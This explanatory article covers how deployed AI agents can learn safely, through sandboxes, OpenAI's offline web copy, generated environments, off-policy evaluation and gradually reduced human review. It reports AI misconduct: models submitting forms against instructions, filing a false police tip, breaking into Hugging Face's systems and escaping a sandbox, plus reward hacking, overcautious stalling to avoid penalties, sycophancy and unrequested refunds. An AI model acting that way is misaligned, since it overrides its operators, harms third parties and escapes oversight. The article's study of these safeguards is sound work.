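# Safe learning for deployed AI agents: sandboxed exploration and gradual reduction of human oversight

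## How a deployed agent learns and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, editing files or moving money. Most current agents combine a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on very large amounts of text, with software that connects the model's output to the tools. After a company deploys an agent, the agent can continue to improve by trying different ways of doing its job and keeping those that turn out well. Some of the methods it tries can do harm, including some of those it keeps. Safe learning is the problem of letting the agent improve while avoiding that harm, or at least the worst of it.

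A customer-service agent at an online shop might handle 1,000 refund requests a day and pass every refund above $50 to a person. The shop might do better if the agent decided refunds up to $100 on its own, because customers would wait less and staff would review fewer cases. A wrong refund is a small failure because the shop loses some money but can often correct the mistake. But the agent also works with customer records, and exposing customers' payment data would be a severe failure, meaning one whose harm is irreversible or greatly exceeds the value of the task.

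An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action in a given situation. Here the policy includes the written $50 threshold and the model's unwritten tendency, learned in training, to accept or doubt a customer's story. A reward is a signal, usually a number, that scores how well an action turned out, such as a customer's rating or the money saved. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Exploration means trying an action whose result is uncertain in order to learn from it. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from having any effect outside, such as a copy of the shop's refund system with invented customers. Human oversight is whatever people do to approve, watch, correct or stop the agent, such as having an employee read the refunds above $50.

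### Why an agent has to explore

With the $50 line in place, the agent never decides a $70 refund, so its logs hold no results from such decisions, and the shop needs those results to judge whether to raise the line. Suppose a person's review costs the shop *c* dollars per case and a wrong decision costs *L* dollars on average. On refunds between $50 and $100, the reviewer errs in a fraction *q* of cases and the agent would err in a fraction *p*. Letting the agent decide saves *c* per case and adds (*p* − *q*)*L* in losses, so the shop saves money when *p* − *q* < *c*/*L*. If a review costs $4 and a wrong decision costs $80, the shop saves money as long as the agent's error rate is less than 5 percentage points above the reviewer's. The shop can find *c* and *L* in its accounts and estimate *q* by auditing its staff, but it can't measure *p* directly until the agent acts on such cases.

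An agent that always takes the action with the best current estimate will stay too cautious here if its first guess at *p* is too high. It leaves the larger refunds to a person, so it gets no new results that could correct the guess. If the first guess is too low, the agent starts deciding the larger refunds and corrects the guess from its mistakes.

The shop could partly get around this by having the agent record what it would have decided on the cases it passes to the employee, then comparing those records with the employee's decisions. This would be very useful, but it measures agreement with the employee, who may be wrong. It also doesn't show how customers would behave once they noticed that a person no longer reviews a $90 claim.

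*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and calls it arguably the most studied of the five. For example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The usual remedy is to program in a response to each known danger, and the paper's concern is that this would stop working for more complex tasks. Designers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, because only a few things can go wrong and they know them all. They are unlikely to be able to list every danger for an agent that runs a power grid. The common exploration methods of the time picked actions at random or treated untried actions as promising, and made no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. The paper adds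 that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since following a bad plan coherently may do more damage than acting at random. This applies fairly well to LLM agents, because they explore by carrying out plans.

In the years that followed, language models learned mainly from human writing and human ratings, which reduced the need to explore. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that this period is ending and that agents will learn predominantly from their own experience. It gives two reasons. First, in fields such as mathematics and coding, the human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. Second, when an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. For example, a shop manager who is certain that a person must review every $70 refund would mark down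 the better policy each time. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards that come from the environment itself, such as exam results for a tutoring agent. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had created over many years and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. A bad proof does no harm when a proof checker rejects it, and much the same is true of failures in the board games and video games that Silver and Sutton list as earlier successes. They concede that those earlier agents did not move from simulation to open-ended reality, and that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also claim safety benefits, because an agent that learns can adapt when its surroundings change, people can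 correct a badly chosen reward step by step, and physical experiments take time, which slows the whole process. This last benefit would hardly apply to a refund desk, where a thousand results come in every day.

Practice is some way behind their forecast. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) described fully autonomous self-improvement as an aspiration rather than the current norm. But partial forms are already in commercial use, and they work through quite different parts of the agent.

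### Three ways an agent changes after deployment

Learning in operation means any lasting change in an agent's behaviour that comes from its own work after deployment. For example, an agent has learned if a conversation with one customer changes how it treats the next, but not if it only follows an instruction, such as a request to reply in Spanish.

Gao and colleagues put this formally. They write the policy as π<sub>θ</sub>(·|*o*), a probability for each possible next action given an observation *o*. The subscript θ stands for two things together: the underlying model, and its context, which includes the instructions and the memory. The available tools settle which actions are possible at all. After task *j* an update rule *f* takes the agent system Π<sub>j</sub>, the record τ<sub>j</sub> of what it did and the feedback *r*<sub>j</sub>, and produces the next version:

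Π<sub>j+1</sub> = *f*(Π<sub>j</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>)

A new note in memory or a new tool is enough to change the agent's policy, even if the model itself stays the same.

The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, often many billions of them. Changing them is usually the slowest way for an agent to learn. According to Cursor, which makes a code editor, most LLM providers release a new model every few months, while Cursor retrains the model behind its typing suggestions on users' reactions and releases new versions throughout the day. The company later did the same with Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new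 version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. One round takes about five hours.

People cannot directly read what an agent has learned from its weights. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such knowledge hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, and gives these as the reasons why most deployed agents rely on stores that people can inspect. After changing the weights, the developer can do little more than test how the new model behaves. Undoing the change means returning to an earlier version, which also discards the good lessons. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic (too eager to please), the full return to the previous version took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Repeated retraining can also wipe out older abilities, an effect called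 catastrophic forgetting. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running LLM systems safely, therefore recommends changing weights less often than memory and surrounding each change with regression tests, which check that what used to work still does.

Memory consists of notes that an agent saves during one task and reads in another. A note takes effect as soon as a later task reads it, which may be seconds after it was saved. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product that stores memories as ordinary files. A log records which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version or redact an entry. Several agents can share one store, so a lesson from one conversation can reach all of them. According to the announcement, memory cut first-pass errors by 97% at the retailer Rakuten, but this is the customer's own figure and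 comes with no explanation of how it was measured. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later feature called "dreaming", which goes through past sessions on a schedule and reorganises the memory, either automatically or after a person has reviewed the changes.

A shop manager with no technical training could read such notes and delete a bad one, which makes memory the easiest of the routes to inspect and undo. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents whose weights stay frozen, points to two faults that can affect any memory as it grows. Similar entries can interfere with one another, and a change to one entry can fail to reach others that depend on it. For example, if the manager deletes the note "this courier always loses parcels", a summary that the agent drew from it can remain.

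Stored tools and skills are the remaining route. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* defines a skill as an organised folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when needed. An agent can also write its own skills. In Voyager, an early system described in *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an LLM agent wrote pieces of code while working in its environment and saved them in a growing library. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) repeats a loop in which it fetches a skill, uses it on the task, and rewrites the library based on feedback. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so skills can take effect as fast as memory does. At the refund desk, a skill might be a script that looks up a delivery and fills in the refund form.

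Inspecting a script requires a programmer, who should preferably also check the other software the script depends on. Text and code have the advantage that people can keep numbered versions of them, which is why *SkillsVote* (2026) regards skill libraries as an auditable way to store experience. If a skill stands alone, the operator can easily withdraw it or restore its previous version. A faulty script is harder to remove once the agent has merged it into several others. For that reason, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) includes, among eight controls that a defensible deployment would need, a log of each time the system adds, refines, merges, splits or prunes a skill.

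The routes also affect one another. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found signs that training the weights can refine how an agent uses the experience it has retained, and OpenAI saw cases in which users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse. Resetting one part may therefore leave some of what the agent learned in another. Resetting an agent also changes only its future behaviour, so it does not undo the refunds the agent has already issued or recover any payment data it has already sent out.

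### Harm while exploring, and harm from what the agent learned

An exploring agent can cause harm as soon as it tries an action. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at the start of its training and may hit people nearby. Any injury remains even if the arm later learns its job perfectly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) calls for agents that respect safety constraints while they learn as well as in normal operation. The agent at the shop might try to settle disputes faster by attaching the full payment record to its reply, and a single attempt would be a severe failure, whatever the agent learned from it.

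An agent can learn harmful behavior from trials that were each harmless. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with positive feedback. The agent begins to offer refunds to customers who have not asked for any. Each refund could be under $50 and within the agent's permissions. The paper also reports experiments on agents that become less safe as they learn.

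Jackson and colleagues report similar problems in Composer, a live product. They at first left invalid tool calls out of its training data, so these calls never earned a negative reward. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. They caught the second through monitoring and changed the reward.

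Jackson and colleagues conclude that a model in live use has more ways to exploit its reward, but that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each exploit works as a bug report. This holds only if the reward captures what users want and users object when something is wrong. A customer who receives an undeserved refund will not complain, and users did not object to the GPT-4o update, at least at first. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The prepared tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

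The two dangers call for different protection. A block on sending payment data outside the shop works on the first attempt, whatever the agent's reason for making it. It does not prevent a slow drift towards generosity, because every action involved is permitted and the drift shows only across many cases. Reviewing each lesson before the agent may use it could catch the drift, but comes too late for harm done while the agent was gathering the lesson. The learning process does not guard against either danger by itself. Gao and colleagues formally define its aim as choosing the update rule that maximises total utility over all tasks, including those on which the agent is still learning. The dangers lower that total only if the measure of utility captures them, and a measure built from customer ratings would miss a leaked card number that no customer has noticed yet.

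### Four answers

Amodei and colleagues listed simulation, exploration within safe bounds and checks by a person among the possible remedies. Current approaches for deployed agents build on these ideas. One is to let the agent explore in a sandbox, where it can try out a $100 limit on simulated customers before anyone applies the result to real ones. Another is to let it handle real requests while people supervise it, less closely as it proves reliable. The agent can also learn from real refunds as it works, asking for help when it is unsure and staying within hard limits, which software outside the agent enforces and its learning cannot change. Or the shop can keep the agent fixed between releases, so that its behaviour changes only after people have reviewed a new version.

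## The case for learning in a sandbox

An agent that starts deciding $70 refunds will get a few wrong. If it has to make mistakes to learn, it should make them in a sandbox, on invented customers with invented money, where they do no harm and the developer can repeat them at will and then erase them.

In October 2026, Anthropic reviewed tests in which its Claude models had used the live internet rather than a sandbox. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes one run in which a model submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step, and another in which a model submitted a police tip form containing invented information. The tip ended up as spam and went no further. The same mistake on a copy of the police website would have shown the developers just as much, without the risk of police acting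 on a false tip.

When mistakes are free, the developer can also afford far more of them. Suppose the refund agent exposes a customer's payment record once in 10,000 conversations. The live desk handles 1,000 requests a day, so it would suffer this severe failure about every ten days. A sandbox that runs 50,000 simulated conversations overnight would produce about five such leaks by morning, and the developers could study all of them before the agent met a single customer. (This assumes that the simulated conversations contain whatever sets off the leak, which is a large assumption.)

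Resetting matters for a less obvious reason. A live customer makes a complaint once, so the shop never learns how the same complaint would have gone if the agent had handled it differently. In a sandbox the agent can go back to the identical starting point and try again, and some of the main training methods rely on this. One is group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the rest of the group:

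*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent handles one disputed parcel eight times, and two attempts end correctly (reward 1) while six do not (reward 0). Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training then makes the choices in the two correct attempts more likely. All eight attempts began from the same complaint, so the differences in score come from what happened afterward and not from how easy or difficult the customer was.

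The argument for sandboxing is strongest early on, when an agent knows least and behaves worst. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing at that stage. As a model gets closer to reaching customers, OpenAI relies more on alignment and other controls.

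### From a copy to a release

The developer first copies the agent's work environment. For the refund desk, the copy includes the refund software, a database of made-up orders, and stand-ins for outside services such as the payment provider. The tools should have the same names, accept the same inputs and fail in the same ways as the real ones, because an agent trained on tools that never fail will not learn what to do when a payment times out. A second language model can play the customers. Each customer has a complaint, a temperament and a fact hidden from the agent, such as whether the parcel arrived.

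Then the developer isolates the copy. OpenAI describes several barriers around its research systems: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers) that separate its work from the machine underneath, and network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. A shop would need less isolation, but it should at least make sure that no password in the copy works outside it and that the card numbers are fake, so that an agent that escaped would have nothing to expose.

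In the sandbox, the agent tries different strategies. An LLM's behavior already varies somewhat from run to run, and the developer can increase the variation by asking for different kinds of approaches. One version might ask for a photograph of every damaged item above $60, while another might immediately refund any customer with two years of orders and no earlier claims.

The scoring can use the figures from the shop's accounts, where a review costs $4 and a wrong decision costs $80. If we ignore the reviewers' errors, a strategy that settles 100 cases with three mistakes earns 400 − 240 = $160, and one with six mistakes loses $80. Any exposure of payment data disqualifies a strategy. The score should come from the final state of the database, since the agent's account of what it did may be wrong. In a sandbox, the designer decides in advance whether each parcel arrived, so the scorer can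 count every undeserved refund, including those that no real customer would report. Supporters of sandboxes could put more emphasis on this advantage over live use.

A score can still reward the wrong behavior. The Tribune reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded its models for working around restrictions on their tools. An agent that learns to do this in a sandbox may continue outside it, even though its attempts inside did no harm.

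After each attempt, the software restores the database, the files and the simulated customer to a saved starting point. The reset should preserve what the agent learned and erase everything else. If a note such as "order 1183 is a fraud" stays in the agent's memory, the agent will get order 1183 right next time without getting better at spotting fraud.

The developer then has to test the winning strategy on cases that weren't used to choose it. Suppose the developer compares 20 strategies on the same 100 cases, and each strategy is actually right 80% of the time. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score around 87%. On fresh cases it should score about 80%. The fresh set should preferably include new kinds of case as well as new customers, for example a courier the agent has never dealt with or a type of fraud missing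 from the training cases.

If the winner still does well, the shop can release it. Larger developers release models in stages. OpenAI, for example, moves a model from sandboxed research to use by its own employees and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each move.

The same trial-and-error cycle has produced commercial agents such as ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser and other software for its user. The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI* reports on an interview in which team members described giving the model its tools in an isolated environment, grading the outcomes, and running the process on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines.

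### Trying a plan on a copy of the live state

A training sandbox holds invented cases, but an agent can also use a sandbox while working on a real case. The system takes a snapshot of the live data, and the agent carries out its plan on the snapshot. A program or a person then reviews the changes. If they are acceptable, the system applies them to the live data. Otherwise, it discards the snapshot and the agent tries something else.

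For example, a software fault might charge 400 customers twice, and the shop might ask its agent to correct the charges. On the copy, the agent's first plan alters 4,000 orders because it treats every repeat purchase as a double charge. The check rejects the result based on the count alone, so nobody has to read the agent's code to see that the plan is wrong. The second plan alters 400 orders, each with two identical charges within the same minute, and the shop commits it.

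Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue in *GoEX* (2024) that people often find it much easier to judge an action after seeing its result than beforehand. Their design for software that runs LLM agents therefore relies on undoing actions, and on limiting the possible damage from actions that can't be undone. Programmers have worked in a similar way for decades. A coding agent can edit a separate branch of a project, run the tests there, and hand over a change that the team can merge or ignore.

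The live data may change while the agent works on the copy, for instance if an employee refunds one of the 400 customers by phone. To avoid refunding that customer twice, the system has to check before committing that the relevant records still match the snapshot, and rerun the plan if they don't. Some actions also can't be tested on a copy. An email to a customer or a bank transfer takes effect in systems the shop does not control, so the software has to hold these actions until the end and release them with the approved changes. This works for a refund notice, but not for a plan whose second step depends on how the customer answers the first.

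A snapshot of live data also contains real payment records. An agent that sends out the snapshot's contents has already caused the severe failure the shop fears most, whereas one that escapes from a training sandbox full of invented customers has no real customer data to leak. A live snapshot therefore needs stronger isolation than invented data, even though the copy may exist for only a few minutes.

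### OpenAI's offline world

By far the most ambitious sandbox that a developer has described in public is OpenAI's copy of the web. The company set it out on 23 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which concerns the training and testing of its frontier models, meaning its most capable ones. In July, agents under test at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then removed live internet access for all frontier models in training and built what it calls an "offline world" for them. On 20 September a model found a way out of it through a configuration mistake, and the company paused frontier training until 1 October while it strengthened the barriers. (Whether such barriers hold is the subject of a later section.)

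The offline world consists of what OpenAI calls "a vast set of indexed and cached web content", according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Models can search these pages and receive saved copies without contacting the sites. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said that models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models also keep the browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments their tasks require, and may communicate only with authorised agents.

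The basic technique is almost as old as the idea of training agents on the web. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), an early project on agents that use websites through mouse and keyboard, built offline approximations of real sites by recording and replaying their traffic with browsers. The aim was to make experiments repeatable, because live websites kept changing. OpenAI now uses the method on a far larger scale, also to protect the websites.

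A cached web is best suited to reading tasks. An agent can practise choosing search terms, following links, comparing sources that disagree and giving up on dead ends. It can attempt the same question thousands of times, and the answer it is scored against won't change between attempts.

Acting is harder to practise on saved pages. A saved page contains only what the site returned when it was recorded, so an agent can fill in a booking form, but somebody has to invent what happens when it presses the button. Simulated sites can fill part of this gap, and UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* mentions simulated versions of the internet alongside the cached copies. However, the agent learns only the behaviour that the designers of a simulation thought to include. If they didn't include a site that charges customers twice for clicking twice, the agent won't encounter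 one in training.

Any cache also lacks some pages. OpenAI sells some organisations a version of ChatGPT that searches only saved pages. *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that its coverage and freshness can vary by site, page, language, region and type of content. This is a separate product, and the cache used for training may well be more complete. But a model that practises on saved pages will still have difficulty with this morning's news, or with a small shop's page that no crawler has visited.

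"Offline" also describes what the models can reach, and the computers themselves still have some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July incident OpenAI reduced the connections through which a model might get out, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it.

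Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how much its models lose by training offline, and UNN notes that the method's effectiveness compared with letting models work on the open internet is still unknown. OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", as quoted by Engadget, but it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. In November it confirmed that the policy still stood. That OpenAI is willing to keep developing its best models this way suggests that it expects the loss to be tolerable, though it had just been through a public scandal and would have had reasons to accept a fairly large one.

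Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about testing. In a report published on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's, it said it had expanded its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations and would keep them until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. As The Tribune describes it, the restriction covers evaluations, and Anthropic was still reviewing its training environments for further incidents, so the two companies' policies overlap but are not the same. Moving tests offline may also make Anthropic's results impossible to compare with anyone else's, because a public benchmark that uses live websites may give different scores on saved ones.

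### Environments that models generate

A cached copy of the web still depends on people having built the original. Researchers have recently begun using language models to generate the practice environment itself, in two different ways.

In the first, a language model generates the environment as the agent acts. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) describes one such system, DreamGym. When the agent clicks on "add to basket", for example, a language model called the experience model reasons step by step about what would happen, then writes the next state of the page and a reward, without any shop software running. To stay realistic, it draws on a store of earlier interactions that starts with real recordings and grows during training. DreamGym also writes new tasks meant to challenge the agent at its current level. The agent learns nothing from a task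 it always solves or always fails, since under a method such as DeepSeek's all its attempts then receive the same reward and every *A*<sub>i</sub> is zero.

The researchers tested the trained agents in existing benchmark environments. On WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, agents that had practised in DreamGym beat all the baselines by more than 30%. WebArena is too slow and awkward for large-scale trial and error, so the baselines there were weak. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is feasible but resource-intensive, DreamGym's agents matched two standard methods without interacting with the environment itself. Agents that trained first in DreamGym and then in the actual environment improved further, and needed far fewer interactions there than agents that started from scratch.

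That last result is probably the most useful for a business, because it suggests that an agent can do the clumsy early part of its learning in an imagined environment and only the finishing in a real one. However, the "real" environments in these experiments were themselves sandboxes, so the results show that skills carry over from an imagined shop to a constructed one. The experiments did not test whether those skills also carry over to a shop with paying customers.

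The second way is to have a model write the environment as a program. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an automated process for this. An agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, fills a database with relevant information, and writes tools for querying it. The agent then proposes a task, a solution, and code that checks solutions, and it makes the task harder round by round. The solution may use only the tools and may not read the database directly, so the task stays hard to solve but easy to check. DeepSeek threw out every task that its model failed in all 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments and 4,417 tasks.

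An environment written in code is more consistent than one generated by a model. If its database lists a parcel as delivered, the parcel stays delivered, whereas a model that generates the shop's responses may contradict this record twenty steps later and reward the agent for the wrong decision. The model-generated environment is easier to extend to situations where nobody can write down the rules, such as an angry customer's next message. The simulated customers at the refund desk combine the two approaches, with fixed facts in a database and a language model that writes the messages.

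DeepSeek also found that training on the generated tasks alone substantially improved performance on separate tests of tool use, including one where agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. Training on programming and web search alone did not improve those results. The choice of environments therefore matters a good deal, and even extensive practice in coding may not prepare an agent to handle customer refunds.

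### Learning from logs

The shop already has records of what an earlier agent did and how it turned out. If the shop could work out from these how a new policy would have performed, it would get the benefit of exploration without taking another risk. Evaluating a policy this way is called off-policy evaluation, because the data come from a different policy.

The old and new policies choose the same actions with different frequencies, and the method corrects for this. Each logged action receives an importance weight, which is the probability that the new policy would take it divided by the probability that the old policy had of taking it:

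*w* = π<sub>new</sub>(*a*|*o*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a*|*o*)

Here *a* is the action and *o* is what the agent observed. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over all logged cases, of the weight times the outcome.

For claims about late parcels under $50, the old agent refunded immediately in 20% of cases and asked for more information in the other 80%. The new agent would refund immediately in 80% and ask for more information in 20%. A logged immediate refund gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, because the new agent would issue four times as many of them, and a logged request for information gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose that in 1,000 logged cases the 200 immediate refunds were worth an average of $6 each to the shop, counting staff time and later purchases, and the 800 requests for information an average of $4 each. The old agent earned an average of $4.40 per case. The estimate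 for the new one is (200 × 4 × 6 + 800 × 0.25 × 4) / 1,000 = $5.60 per case, which the shop can calculate without issuing any extra refunds.

The method works only if the old policy sometimes tried the action. The old agent had zero probability of deciding a $70 refund, so the formula would divide by zero. Logs therefore let a new policy learn only from actions the old one tried.

Long tasks cause a different problem. The weight for a whole task is the product of the weights for its steps, so ten steps with a weight of 4 each give 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million. The new agent would take this path in about 11% of tasks (0.8<sup>10</sup>). The old agent took it about once in ten million tasks, so at 1,000 tasks a day the shop would wait roughly 27 years to see it. Until then, the estimate leaves out much of what the new agent would do. When the path does appear, that one task counts as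 much as a million others, and the estimate jumps by an amount that depends on that customer's outcome.

A standard rule of thumb is that *n* logged tasks are worth about *n*/*E*[*w*²] direct trials of the new policy, where *E*[*w*²] is the average squared weight. For a single step in this example, the average is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 3.25, so 1,000 logged cases are worth about 300 direct trials. For ten steps, it is 3.25<sup>10</sup>, or about 131,000, so a year of logs, with 365,000 tasks, would be worth fewer than three direct trials. Each step an LLM agent takes consists of many tokens, each with its own probability, so the real figures are usually much worse.

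In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tried to make such estimates safe to act on. A simple average doesn't show how wrong it may be, so their method calculates a lower bound that the new policy's true value will exceed with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. A company can then decline to deploy any policy whose bound falls below its current performance. They handled the enormous weights by cutting off the largest values. If outcomes are never negative, this can only lower the estimate, so a lower bound on the reduced figure is also valid for the true one. They applied the method to digital marketing, where a company has many short interactions to learn from. On a long task, the bound would still be valid, but so low that the company would almost never deploy a new policy.

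Today the weights are used mainly where they stay small. For one-step decisions, such as which advertisement to show, analysts often combine them with a model that predicts the outcome. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) sets out this approach, which gives a sound estimate if either the prediction or the logged probabilities are right. In training LLMs, the weights correct for the slight difference between the model that produced an attempt and the updated model that learns from it. Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method, removes the incentive to push a weight outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Cursor collects new data for each five-hour round, which also helps keep the two models close.

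For a long task, it is more practical to take the request from the log and have the new agent handle it from the start. The recorded conversation is useful only until the new agent does something its predecessor did not, because the log doesn't show how the customer would have replied. A simulated customer then has to take over, and the developer is back in the sandbox with better starting material. Alternatively, the new agent can run alongside the people who do the work and only propose actions. This is called shadow mode, and it belongs to the case for supervised use.

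### What a faithful copy costs

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then had to review every other type of work separately to decide what could safely resume.

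An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said the models cannot simply be disconnected from the internet, because training runs need many outside tools and resources and thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments, UNN reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that in the extreme case of physically separating the data centres from the internet, research teams would have to move to the data centres. He doubted that the extra security would justify the expense, particularly for a company that did it alone. Both were speaking about frontier laboratories. The engineer still regarded the problem as solvable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, and the offline world has since given some support to that view.

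The shop has the more ordinary problem of keeping its sandbox up to date. It can probably copy its own refund software in a few weeks, but it then has to update the copy whenever a connected system changes, and this work grows with the number of systems the agent uses. If the courier renames its "delivered" status in March and nobody updates the sandbox, the agent spends April practising on parcel records that no longer match the real ones. Generated environments reduce the work of building the first version, but the shop still has to notice when the courier changes something.

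Some tasks can't be simulated well even with unlimited money, because they consist of dealing with people. The shop wants to know whether a customer who gets a quick $90 refund will buy again, and whether dishonest customers will tell others about it. A simulated customer's behavior reflects the assumptions of its designer or underlying model. If the designer assumes that 2% of claims are false, the agent will learn a policy suited to 2%, and a thousand times as many simulated claims will only make it more confident in that figure. The same applies to agents that sell, negotiate or teach. The shop can narrow the range of plausible responses by basing its simulated customers on real complaints, but it can observe how people respond to the new policy only after the policy has reached them.

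## The case for loosening oversight as reliability is shown

A sandbox can't show the shop how real customers will respond to its agent. The shop can find out by giving the agent real requests while employees check its decisions, then have them check less as good results accumulate. Supporters of this approach argue that an agent's performance on real work can be learned only from real work, because live requests include this month's frauds and the courier's actual records, with any mistakes they contain. The employees can stop most of the agent's early errors before they reach a customer.

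They also argue that reviewers should spend their time where errors are still likely. Suppose staff review 200 refunds above $50 each day, of which 100 are for late parcels, 60 for damaged items and 40 for disputed deliveries, where the courier marked the parcel as delivered but the customer says it never came. Without review, the agent would get 2% of the late parcels wrong, 7% of the damaged items and 15% of the disputed deliveries. If each wrong decision costs $80, a review that catches every error saves an average of $1.60 on a late parcel, $5.60 on a damaged item and $12 on a disputed delivery. Each review costs $4, so the shop loses $2.40 on every late parcel it reviews, or $240 a day. The staff could spend those hours on the disputed deliveries instead.

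Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, make the general case by analogy with self-driving cars. Early systems such as lane-keeping support required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Later cars could change lanes on a motorway while the driver watched the road. At each step engineers found unusual situations they had missed, and drivers learned when to take over. Cheng and colleagues want agents to go through similar stages, with human intervention reduced only after measurable improvement. They expect agents to progress faster than cars did, because digital feedback arrives sooner and the physical risks are lower. That seems right for common mistakes at a desk with 1,000 requests a day, but it is less convincing for severe failures, which may take years to show up in a log even with fast feedback.

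Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety priorities by more than 100 contributors, also proposes relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, so that "expanded agent autonomy is earned rather than granted by default". People who run computer networks have worked this way for years. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, reports that they grade autonomy through access control, approval procedures, fixed times for making changes, and progressive rollout, which applies a change to a small part of the system first.

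### From shadow mode to sampled audits

An agent usually starts in shadow mode, where it records what it would have decided but cannot change any decision. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, uses this definition for an automated checker of approval requests, but it also fits a refund agent. The employee handles the refund, and the agent's proposal goes into a log. The employee should decide before seeing the proposal, since otherwise some of their agreement will come from copying the agent.

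Because the employees may be wrong, the shop should have a senior colleague settle the disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom. Suppose the agent and the employees disagree on 80 of 1,000 cases, and the colleague sides with the agent in 30 and with the employees in 50. The agent's error rate is then 2 percentage points above the employees'. Mistakes that both made add equally to both error rates, so they don't affect this difference. The shop needs only the difference to decide whether to stop reviewing, and 2 points is within the 5 that its costs allow.

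This works best for single decisions. In a longer conversation, the comparison stops being valid once the employee takes a step the agent would not have taken, as also happens with old logs.

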